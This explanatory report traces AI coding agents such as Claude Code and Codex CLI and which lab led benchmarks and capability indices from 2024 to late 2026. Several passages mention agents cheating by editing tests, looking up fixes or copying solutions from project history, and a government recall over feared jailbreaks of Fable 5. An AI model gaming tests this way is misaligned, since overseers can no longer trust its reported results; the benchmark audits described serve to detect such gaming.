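Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming tool that works in the terminal (the window where programmers type commands), on 24 February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool 51 days later and Google 121 days later. Anthropic also had the best scores on many tests of software work, but not continuously. By the companies' own figures, OpenAI led one major coding test in the winter of 2025–26, and Anthropic was more than 20 points ahead on it by June 2026. In September, the two companies' newest models had close scores.

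### A model in a loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, called a harness or scaffold, that carries out the model's commands. Suppose a website accepts usernames it should reject. To fix this, the model asks to search the files for the code that checks usernames, and the harness runs the search and returns the results. The model reads the file containing that code, edits a line and runs the tests. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and tries again.

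The harness can be simple. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one with a tool for running commands and two for viewing or changing files. After each action, the harness returns the result and a reminder of how many tokens are left. It sends the whole history back to the model at every step, so the total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 × N(N + 1)/2 tokens over N steps, or about five million over 100 steps.

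Training on closed questions, such as contest mathematics, prepares a model for only part of this work because those questions contain all the information it needs. A coding agent has to find the relevant information itself, and each edit changes the files it must work with next. Reinforcement learning can reward the agent for passing tests, but one reward may have to cover a hundred actions, and every practice attempt needs a working copy of the software. The agent may also learn to cheat by editing the tests or looking up the fix. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it did not describe its training method beyond stating a general preference for business tasks over contest problems.

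### The order of the products

OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 language model, was a forerunner of coding agents. It wrote code from a prompt but did not work through a project in a loop. OpenAI reused the name for its 2025 agent, Codex CLI. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, quoted the new tool's instruction to the model not to confuse the tool with the 2021 model.

Claude Code could search and edit files, run tests and send finished changes to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic said that in early testing, Claude Code completed some tasks in one pass that would take a person at least 45 minutes. The company wanted to learn how developers used the tool to improve later models. OpenAI had benefited similarly from customers' requests when it built InstructGPT.

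OpenAI released Codex CLI on 16 April 2025 alongside its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*). Willison thought Codex CLI looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code. Google followed on 25 June with Gemini CLI, which gave individuals up to 1,000 free requests a day (Mullen and Salva, 2025, *Gemini CLI*).

These entry lags of 51 and 121 days are short partly because OpenAI and Google already had reasoning models and mainly needed to build a harness. Demand was harder to foresee. In *Gemini CLI*, Willison (2025) writes that he had expected terminal tools to remain a niche interest, but by June 2025 he had heard from many people spending hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code. Despite OpenAI's later start, Codex had more than three million weekly users by April 2026, according to *Codex CLI at One Year* (Vaughan, 2026).

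### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, was the standard test of coding agents for about 18 months. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the model has solved the problem without breaking anything else.

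Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released on 22 October 2024 as state of the art for real-world software engineering, and the company claimed the best SWE-bench Verified result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% on the same benchmark that April, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI*. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had shrunk to four or five problems by December 2025, when *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) listed 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

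OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). In one case, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

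The models' training data also included some of the solutions, because the projects and their fixes are public. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled other fixes from short hints. All three companies' scores were therefore suspect.

Later scores are hard to reconcile with the audit. If 82 of the 500 problems were practically impossible to solve fairly, no model should have scored much above 84%. But R&D World (2026) lists 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so it solved at least 57 of those 82 if it attempted the full set. It may have memorized fixes, or the flaws may have been less serious than OpenAI thought. Either way, a high score on this test had become poor evidence of a lead.

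### SWE-bench Pro and the order it gave

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, made by Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Scale took the 731 public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and built a separate set of 276 tasks from start-ups' private code.

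The table compares the companies' own scores. The SWE-bench Pro results come from AI Stats, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* and The Decoder (2026).

| Test and date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | GPT-5.2, 80.0% | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.2% |
| Pro, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 52.0% | GPT-5.2 Codex, 56.4% | none |
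| Pro, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53.4% | GPT-5.4, 57.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54.2% |
| Pro, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 80.3% | GPT-5.5, 58.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54.2% |

In December 2025, then, Anthropic led on the old test and OpenAI on the new one. By April Anthropic was ahead on the new test too, since Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 there, according to a guide by baeseokjae (2026). Fable 5 then extended the lead to almost 22 points. (R&D World attributes the 80.3% to Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model, and gives Fable 5 80.0%.)

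OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI was far behind Anthropic on the test by then, so it had a motive to discredit the test. But Artificial Analysis had already removed the test from its coding index in mid-June because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from a project's history.

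OpenAI also pointed out that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when the benchmark launched, but it scores 41.8% on Scale's later leaderboard, which allows most models 250 turns with no limit on cost. Looser limits therefore probably explain part of the rise.

### What independent testers found

In July 2026, TechCentral (2026) named OpenAI the leader in coding because GPT-5.4 was first on Scale's independent SWE-bench Pro leaderboard. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9%, each with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the ranges do not quite overlap. This is good evidence against an unbroken Anthropic lead, but it concerns models from early 2026, and Scale had not listed Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since taken first place on the leaderboard with 61.5%.

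CAIS tested the same OpenAI and Anthropic models and got the opposite order. In a basic harness that only let models type terminal commands, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. GPT-5.4 improved to 54.7% in OpenAI's own Codex, still two points behind Opus 4.6. The small GPT-5.4 nano gained more from Codex, rising from 37.4% to 52.1%.

CAIS also hid each project's history and blocked access to GitHub, because agents could use either to find existing fixes. Scale ran its top entries with mini-swe-agent, which CAIS says allows this kind of cheating unless testers add safeguards. This makes the CAIS result somewhat more trustworthy, though Scale may have added its own safeguards. GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.6 is therefore uncertain.

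The contest also looked closer on a broader measure, the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, which averages three tests and scores the model and harness together. After the firm replaced the index's SWE-bench Pro tasks in June, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 73 and one point behind Fable 5. Much of GPT-5.5's apparent weakness had come from the discarded tasks, on which it scored only 31.

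Anthropic's advantage was clearer when the standard for acceptable code was higher. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 4.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 later scored 29.3%. But GPT-5.5 sometimes needed only a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.8, so it was better value for some users.

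Anthropic's models also did well on code that was unlikely to be in training data. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on Scale's public projects but 14.9% on its private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell less, from 22.7% to 17.8%. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 ranked first with 38.8% in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which uses private code from working companies, and GPT-6 Astra came second. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so this result adds modest support.

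### Whether Anthropic led only in software

In 2025 Anthropic sometimes led in coding while trailing elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed first place on SWE-bench Verified in February, when OpenAI's o1 was still slightly ahead on the ECI. In December, Opus 4.5 led SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of tasks done through the terminal. But in Buntz's comparison it scored 37.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, well below GPT-5.2's 52.9%, and 25.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. These results fit the weak evidence from Ho and colleagues that Anthropic tuned its models more for code.

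By mid-2026 Anthropic had become a leader in general ability as well as coding. Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by four points over Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*. TechCentral's July survey, which named OpenAI the leader in coding, found Anthropic models in all five top places on Arena's text leaderboard. On the ECI, Fable 5 was practically level with GPT-5.5 Pro.

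### How long rivals took to match Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat its reported score on SWE-bench Pro 17 days after that release, with 55.6%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it 87 days after. These are probably the shortest defensible estimates of how long each company took to catch up, because they rely on the companies' own tests. On Scale's leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 41.0%, below Opus 4.5's 45.9%, although the margins of error overlap.

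OpenAI was stronger still on Terminal-Bench. In early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, according to *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*. OpenAI ran its model in Codex and Anthropic used a simpler harness, so the software around the models may explain some of the 12-point gap.

Rivals took longer to match Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September and scored 57.9% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 55.8% for the new Claude Fable 5.1. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* chose tests run under comparable conditions. But this version of Terminal-Bench has only 66 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, so the difference amounts to one or two tasks.

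Astra's margin was larger on FrontierSWE v2, where Hindustan Times reports that it scored 65.5% to Fable 5.1's 56.3%. If Fable 5.1 was at least as good at coding as Fable 5, OpenAI matched Fable 5 in about three months and Google in at most about five, since Gemini 4 Carbon had also passed Fable 5.1 by November.

Anthropic then regained first place on FrontierSWE v2 with Fable 5.2. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* compares the two models only on professional and legal work, so it does not show which is better at coding.

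## Who led from March 2024 to December 2026

OpenAI led on general capability for most of the period from March 2024 to the summer of 2026, including months when Anthropic had the best scores on coding tests. Seventeen models held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between March 2024 and the beginning of September 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's long lead. OpenAI made 12 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. Between September and November 2026, each of the three companies released a model with a good claim to first place. Anthropic's scored highest of the three on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

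Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, also held the lead. Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched it off for every customer to comply with a US government order, and nobody could use it for 19 days.

### The leaders in order

The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. It lists each model that scored higher than every model released before it, and a model's time at the top runs until the next listed model was released. The table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro from its experimental release on 25 March 2025.

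| Model | Company | Took first place | ECI | Points above previous leader | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 96 |
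| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
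| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 84 by 1 September |

The 16 completed leads lasted between 22 and 98 days, with a median of 48. No model after o1 led for as long as o1 did, although Fable 5 was getting close when the data ended.

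Most of these models beat the previous leader by a small margin. The new and old leaders' 90% intervals are separate in only two of the 17 changes, when o1-mini passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (whose score Epoch fixes at 130) and when o1 passed o1-mini. In the other 15, the new leader was only probably better. The order is much more certain between models several places apart in the sequence of leaders. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro's whole interval lies above that of Gemini 3 Pro, three places earlier.

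When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as METR measures it. If that relationship held throughout, the 36 points between Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5 represent about seven doublings. Thirteen of the 17 changes amounted to half a doubling or less, which a customer might not notice in everyday use.

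### How much depends on OpenAI's Pro models

Five of OpenAI's 12 leading models are Pro versions, which use more computing on each answer and cost more than the standard models. Leaving them out changes how long individual models led, but not which company led on any date. Without o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, o3 would have led for 113 days and GPT-5 for 103, both longer than o1. Leads therefore appear to shorten in 2025 partly because OpenAI started selling two versions of the same generation a couple of months apart.

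The Pro versions also widened OpenAI's margins. GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by two points, while the standard GPT-5.2, released on the same day, beat it by only a quarter of a point. In April 2026 the standard GPT-5.5 scored three points below GPT-5.5 Pro.

Rivals sold similar versions, but Epoch AI gives no ECI score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think or xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, so the comparison somewhat favours OpenAI. The missing Deep Think score matters more, because Google released that model on 1 August 2025, six days before GPT-5. If it would have scored above 147.5, Google DeepMind briefly led that month.

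### Anthropic and OpenAI trade places in 2024

Epoch's September data slightly strengthens the case that Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's models. The June data had no score for the early version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI was selling when Claude 3 Opus came out. In the September data, that version scores 126.0, half a point below Claude 3 Opus and just below the original GPT-4. The intervals around these scores still overlap almost completely.

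OpenAI retook the lead after 40 days with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, and replaced that with GPT-4o five weeks later. Google released an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro the day after GPT-4o. It scored 1.6 points below GPT-4o, but would have been close to first place before GPT-4o came out.

Anthropic took the lead again on 20 June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held it for 84 days. Epoch speculatively estimates that Anthropic used 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, only about 30% more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores almost four points higher than GPT-4. OpenAI's August and November updates to GPT-4o together added about half a point, which was not enough to win the lead back.

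What ended Anthropic's lead was a new kind of model. OpenAI's o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points, more than a year of progress at the rate of the time. Among ordinary chat models, the contest continued without OpenAI:

| Best model without built-in reasoning | Company | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September version | Google DeepMind | 24 September 2024 | 132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | 134.3 |
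| Gemini 2.0 Flash, first version | Google DeepMind | 11 December 2024 | 135.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February version | Google DeepMind | 5 February 2025 | 135.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 |

If no company had released a reasoning model, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have shared the lead all winter. OpenAI's advantage in those months came entirely from the new training method.

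With GPT-4.5, even a much larger scale of pretraining was no longer enough by itself to take first place. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, about 18 times as many as for GPT-4. It became the best non-reasoning model but scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had already been selling for ten weeks.

### OpenAI's long run in 2025

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from OpenAI's o1 in March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 three weeks later. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 117 days before releasing it, so Google's lead fell between o3's announcement and its release. However, the o3 that OpenAI released in April may have differed from the one it showed in December.

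OpenAI then kept first place until mid-November, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Its closest challenger was Elon Musk's xAI, which released Grok 4 on 9 July. Grok 4 scores 146.9, 0.6 points below o3-pro and 0.15 below o3. No company other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has come closer to first place since the release of Claude 3 Opus.

GPT-5 widened the gap again in August. It scored 150.0, three points above Grok 4 and four above the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had improved its models without a larger training run.

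Anthropic was well behind on the ECI that summer. Claude Opus 4.1, released two days before GPT-5, scored 144.4. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, that put the company almost five months behind. It was even slightly below a model from Alibaba that anyone could download, which scored 144.8. (Epoch warns that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, so Alibaba's score may flatter it.)

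Claude Code was nevertheless becoming popular with programmers at the time, and Anthropic soon recovered on the general index. Its best score rose by 18 points in the ten months from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5, a pace of about 21 points a year.

### Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, but it scored slightly below GPT-5. Five days later, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1, nearly three points above GPT-5 Pro. On 24 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored almost the same as GPT-5.

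Buntz wrote that Gemini 3 had quickly eclipsed GPT-5.1 and that Opus 4.5 also generally outclassed GPT-5.1. The ECI supports the first judgement much better than the second, since Opus 4.5 scores only 0.3 points above GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5's clearest advantage was in coding.

Sam Altman responded by declaring an internal "code red", according to a Bloomberg report that Buntz cites, and OpenAI fast-tracked a model codenamed Garlic. Google's management had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI released the new model as GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

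The companies' own results show where OpenAI had gained most.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 52.9% | 54.2% | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 92.4% | 93.2% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| AIME 2025, contest mathematics | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.5% | 36.6% | 37.5% | 41.0% |

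OpenAI was far ahead of Google on abstract puzzles, almost level on science questions, and still behind on Humanity's Last Exam. Deep Think, the version of Google's model meant for hard problems, beat GPT-5.2 Pro on two of the three tests that both have scores for. OpenAI's return to first place on the ECI in December is therefore less certain than the two-point margin suggests.

It is also unclear how much difference the code red made. OpenAI could hardly have planned and trained a major model in 23 days, so it must have had GPT-5.2 well under way before Gemini 3 Pro came out. An emergency effort could have improved the final stages of training and brought the release forward, but that would probably have shortened Google's lead by only weeks.

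### Four OpenAI leaders in a row

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI built for programming, scored 156.2 on the general index and took first place from GPT-5.2 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, a tenth of a point below GPT-5.2 Pro.

Anthropic came closer to leading that day than it appears from the September scores. On Epoch's June figures, Opus 4.6 scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.2 Pro and only 0.3 below GPT-5.3 Codex. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex a week later, Anthropic would have led for that week on those figures.

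OpenAI then moved ahead quickly, releasing GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Its rivals' new models made smaller gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 in February, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 in April.

| Date | OpenAI's new leader | Best model from another company | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 |
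| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 |

These four models led for between 28 and 56 days each, but those short leads understate OpenAI's advantage. A newer OpenAI model ended each of the first three, and OpenAI's distance from the best rival nearly tripled between December and April. By 23 April the gap was equal to about five months of progress. About half of it came from comparing a Pro model with Anthropic's standard one, but even the standard GPT-5.5 was 2.7 points ahead.

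Frequent releases can therefore shorten the time a model leads even while its maker is moving further ahead of its rivals, and this case is the clearest example in the table.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic closed that gap in less than seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, scored 157.7, still four points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June and scored 162.5.

A rise of almost five points in 12 days is too fast to represent 12 days' work. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had shown the underlying model, Mythos, to a small group of users earlier in the year. OpenAI's five-month lead in April was in products that customers could buy, and Anthropic already had something stronger in development.

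The news site ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's announcement that Fable 5 had taken the lead, scoring 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Anthropic had not led since Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost first place 635 days earlier. The margin was also under a point in the September data, and GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead in Epoch's June figures, so the two models are practically equal on this measure. Among standard versions only, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by a much more convincing 3.8 points.

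### The leader that nobody could use

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

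The government acted on national security grounds, fearing that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass the safeguards that stop them from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the evidence justified a recall. By the company's account, the government's letter gave no details, and officials had described only one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that a demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

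Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it conceded that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to some narrow jailbreaks and that somebody would probably find a broad one eventually. It mainly objected to the standard for recalling a model. If one narrow jailbreak were enough, it argued, no leading developer could release anything new.

In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

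The withdrawal does not change Fable 5's time at the top in the table, because Epoch counts from one release to the next. It would matter a lot if the leader on a given day had to be a model that people could use that day.

| Period | Best model released so far | Best model that ordinary customers could use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 June to 1 July | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
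| 1 July to 1 September | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 |

By the stricter rule, Fable 5 led for 65 of the 84 days up to 1 September. OpenAI regained first place for the other 19 without releasing anything, which raises GPT-5.5 Pro's total from 47 days to 66. Both rules are reasonable. Epoch's suits the question of which company can build the best model, since Anthropic did not become less capable on 12 June. The stricter rule, which puts OpenAI first that week, suits a business that was choosing a supplier then.

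For about a week, which company led also depended on the customer, because Mythos 5 was available to selected American companies but not to European ones. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

OpenAI faced restrictions too. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June and delayed the public launch. Altman said this was not quite the process the company thought optimal. Epoch dates the release of the GPT-5.6 models to 9 July. Around the same time, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

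A thirty-day wait is more than half the median time a company holds the lead. If every company waits equally long, the order of the leaders will not change, and public models will run a month further behind what the laboratories have. But officials could decide which company leads if the waits differ. Release dates had always depended on each company's caution and commercial plans, and from June 2026 they also depended on negotiations with the US government.

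### A tie in the summer of 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's three new models, scored 161.1. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which cost less to run than Fable 5, scored 161.6. Neither passed Fable 5 in the September data. In July, Epoch had ranked Sol first, as The Decoder reported, and by that ranking Fable 5 had led for only 30 days. The three models, from two companies, scored within a point and a half of each other, so their order means little.

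Progress at the top had also slowed. Epoch's straight line through the leading reasoning models reached 165.3 on 3 September, almost three points above Fable 5. The frontier was still just inside the range Epoch would expect for a new leader, so this was not strong evidence of a lasting slowdown. But the slower progress helps explain why Fable 5 stayed in front for so long, whereas GPT-4 lasted because it was far ahead at launch.

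Google DeepMind fell well behind in these months. It released only small, fast Flash models, and its best ECI score remained the 154.6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, until Gemini 3.7 Flash raised it to 157.1 on 13 August. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had scored 157.3 in July, so Google was not even third among companies by best score. The difference between those two models is far too small to be certain which is better, but both were about five points behind Fable 5.

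### September to December 2026

OpenAI ended the stalemate with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the world's most intelligent and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Nine months earlier, GPT-5.2 had scored 40.3% on the easier tiers. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

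These scores make it very likely that Astra passed Fable 5 on general capability. If so, Fable 5 led for 86 days, the longest run of any Claude model and two days longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The scores also make the next leader harder to identify, because a later model cannot beat 100%.

Anthropic responded that month with Claude Fable 5.1, which roughly matched Astra on some coding tests and trailed it on others. Google DeepMind, which had no model near the top in August, was back in the lead by the autumn with Gemini 4. Hindustan Times wrote that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had set the frontier benchmark shortly before Anthropic's next release. Google DeepMind's slow summer was probably due more to the timing of its large models than to a lasting loss of ability.

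Anthropic retook first place in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS. Hindustan Times also gives results outside ordinary programming:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, scientific research tasks | Claude Mythos 5.2, 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
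| RoboDojo, control of a simulated two-armed robot | Claude Fable 5.2, 64.9% | 29.8% | none |

Anthropic's lead on RoboDojo is large, while on scientific research its best score belongs to the restricted Mythos 5.2.

The ECI seems to fit the same sequence of companies. In the table above, first place passed from one company to another nine times, and Globaia counted 12 such changes up to November 2026. The returns to first place of OpenAI with Astra, Google DeepMind with Gemini 4 and Anthropic with Fable 5.2 would account for the other three. The match is not conclusive, because recalculating old scores can add or remove a change.

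Both rivals responded within days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second on its index, behind Fable 5.2. A day later, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic held first place on that index and OpenAI second, after a lead that had lasted only a few weeks.

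The change in the lead made little practical difference to many users. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged that Fable 5.2 was not much better than Anthropic's existing Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended Fable 5.2 for hard, complex or very long tasks. Anthropic itself advised customers to use Opus 5.5 for most work.

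## How the leader changes with the measure

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by five points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By the end of October, after Artificial Analysis had revised the index three times, Fable 5.1 trailed Astra by eight points.

The leader also differed between rankings on the same date. In early November, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Artificial Analysis and Arena, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Some leads appear on only one measure, or one version of it, while others appear whichever measure is used.

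### Three revisions in two months

| Index version | Introduced | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 66 | 61 | Fable 5.1 by 5 |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | 57 | 55 | Fable 5.1 by 2 |
| 4.3 | 7 September 2026 | 53 | 53 | level |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 49 | 57 | Astra by 8 |

*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives Carbon a score of 59, two points above Astra and ten above Fable 5.1. The last row is calculated from those gaps.

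The index is a weighted average, so the gap between models A and B is:

gap = Σ w_i × (a_i − b_i)

Here w_i is the weight of test i, and a_i and b_i are the two models' scores on it. Replacing or reweighting a test can therefore change the gap even if the models stay the same.

In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests. AA-Briefcase, the firm's own test of multi-week office projects, got 15% of the weight, and GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, got 10%. The firm dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because the best models had little room left to improve on it.

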